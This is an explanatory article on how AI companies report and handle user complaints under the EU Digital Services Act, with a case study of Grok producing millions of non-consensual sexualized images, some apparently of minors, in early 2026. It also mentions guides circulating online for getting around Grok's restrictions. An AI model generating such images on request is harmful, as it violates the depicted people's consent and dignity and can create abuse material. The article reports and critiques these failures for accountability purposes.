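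The main thing missing from Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is a list of which aspects of Claude.ai it covers. It probably covers web search and shared conversations, where users see content from other people, but not ordinary private chats. If so, a user could report a dangerous answer from Claude in a private chat without adding to the published count. Anthropic also notes that the EU's template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The company's EU user numbers are well below 45 million, according to Anthropic's *Designated point of contact for users in the EU*, so the Commission's strictest rules, including the audits, don't apply to it.

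OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the accompanying spreadsheet sorts notices by the category the reporter chose. If a user reports a threat as "self-harm" and OpenAI removes it as violence, the notice stays under self-harm. The count therefore shows what people complained about, including complaints that OpenAI rejected. OpenAI can also take several enforcement actions over one piece of content, such as hiding it and closing the account, and it counts each one. It includes warnings in its suspension count.

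OpenAI's published response times for broad categories can be misleading. The company calculates the median for each subcategory, then takes the median of those medians without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose a category has three subcategories. Two get five reports each, with medians of one hour and two hours, and the third gets 990 reports, with a median of 300 hours. The published figure would be two hours, although about half of all reports took 300 hours or more. The subcategory medians and report counts are therefore more informative than the category figure. A published time of "0 hours" means between one and 30 minutes.

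A shared template doesn't make companies' figures comparable either. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that YouTube reported near-zero recall for its automated moderation of users' content and near-perfect recall for ads. YouTube is very unlikely to miss almost all the violating content users post, so it has probably interpreted the measure in an unusual way.

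The other providers' chatbots are even harder to find in such data. The tables in Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 cover Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but have no column for Gemini. A dashboard by Kieran Maynard combines EU reports on 33 services for the second half of 2025. It lists Bing, Facebook, Instagram and X, among others, but no chatbot by name.

### Grok in early 2026

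xAI's chatbot Grok is available as a separate service and inside the social network X. In late December 2025 it gained a feature for altering images, and X users soon discovered that they could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person. Grok then posted the result in public. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes millions of such images, mostly of women and girls, and writes that it took the companies weeks to get control.

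The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites reports of about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, thousands of which appeared to show minors. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites CCDH's figure of at least 23,000 abuse images of children.

User reports could not have contained the three million images Grok posted in two weeks, or about 214,000 a day. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take nearly 1,800 hours a day, or more than 220 people working eight-hour shifts. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to press coverage of internal documents that Vergnolle cites. At that scale, only checking each image before Grok posted it could have worked.

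X first responded by limiting the tool to paying subscribers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. Fewer people could then make the images, but the images were just as harmful. In mid-January X said that Grok would stop undressing real people where this is illegal, as IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported. A filter based on the requester's location does little for a victim whose photo someone alters in another country. An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission.

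In June, a *Wired* investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered the same failure. Any images made before January were old material that xAI hadn't finished removing, and any made later had got past the new filter. These faults need different fixes, so a company should record when each reported image was made.

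There is much less evidence about how X handled reports. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, sued xAI and X in November 2026 over images that Grok allegedly made from a photo of her, including some that removed her hijab. In her complaint, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she says that she reported the images around January 2 and that X hid them only from her. No court has ruled on this claim, but if it is true, the report would have seemed to her to have worked. Testers of a reporting channel should therefore check the result from a second account.

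Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later. The European Commission announced a second investigation on January 26 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

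Neither regulator had reached a decision by early December. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and set aside for now the question of how X handles reports of content harmful to children, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X's duty to make illegal content easy to report still seems to be part of the case.

UK law also treats identical images differently depending on where Grok made them. Other users can see an image that Grok posts on X, so X must assess the risk of illegal images and remove them quickly. Most of those duties don't apply if someone makes the same image in the standalone Grok service and doesn't share it with other users there. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore couldn't investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images. Since February 6, it has been a crime in the UK to create or request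 such an image of someone without their consent, but the user can be prosecuted without the victim having any way to report the image through the service.

Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. They allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. SpaceX has responded with a long public statement. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the same week Vergnolle's article appeared. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced its existing ones.

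### Four measures of a reporting channel

Outsiders could judge a channel much better if providers published a few simple measures. The last column covers OpenAI and Anthropic only.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What could mislead | Do they publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who find the channel | Give people a harmful answer to report and count how many succeed without help | People in a test try harder than they would at home | No |
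| Time to first reply | Median wait for a reply from a person, counting reports that got none | Automatic receipts; leaving out unanswered reports | No; OpenAI gives the median time to take action, for the EU |
| Share of reports acted on | Reports that led to action, divided by all reports | Spam lowers it, and so does a strict reviewer | In part, through the EU template |
| Repeat harm after a fix | Rerun reported prompts after each fix and count harmful answers | The fix may work only on the exact wording | No |

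A company can measure the first of these, the share of people who manage to send a report, with an afternoon or two of testing. If 40 out of 50 people succeed, the share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The test group should include some people without an account and some in the age group the app serves. Logs can't replace this test because they don't show who looked for the button and gave up.

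A median reply time has to include reports that got no answer, because otherwise a company could improve its figure by ignoring difficult reports. In CCDH's test, OpenAI answered only one of 20 reports, so the median among answered reports was that single reply's seven days. The median among all 20 was more than 14 days, because the others had no reply when the researchers stopped tracking them.

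Faster reviews also don't guarantee good decisions. X now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. The first showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X took down illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

The share of reports acted on is most useful when published with the total number of reports and the reasons for action. Automattic, which owns the blogging service Tumblr, publishes how many notices of illegal content it received and how many led to action. It separates content that broke its own guidelines from content it found unlawful, and gives a median time in hours. AI providers could publish the same figures for reports about their models' answers, worldwide and including private chats, but they would need to define "action"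 more broadly to include changes to the model or its filters.

Repeat harm is the hardest to measure and matters most to the person who reported. After fixing a reported fault, the fitness app's owners could run the original prompt 100 times, along with several rewordings. Even if none of the 100 answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 3%. If 1,000 people a month ask something similar, the app could still produce up to about 30 dangerous meal plans a month.
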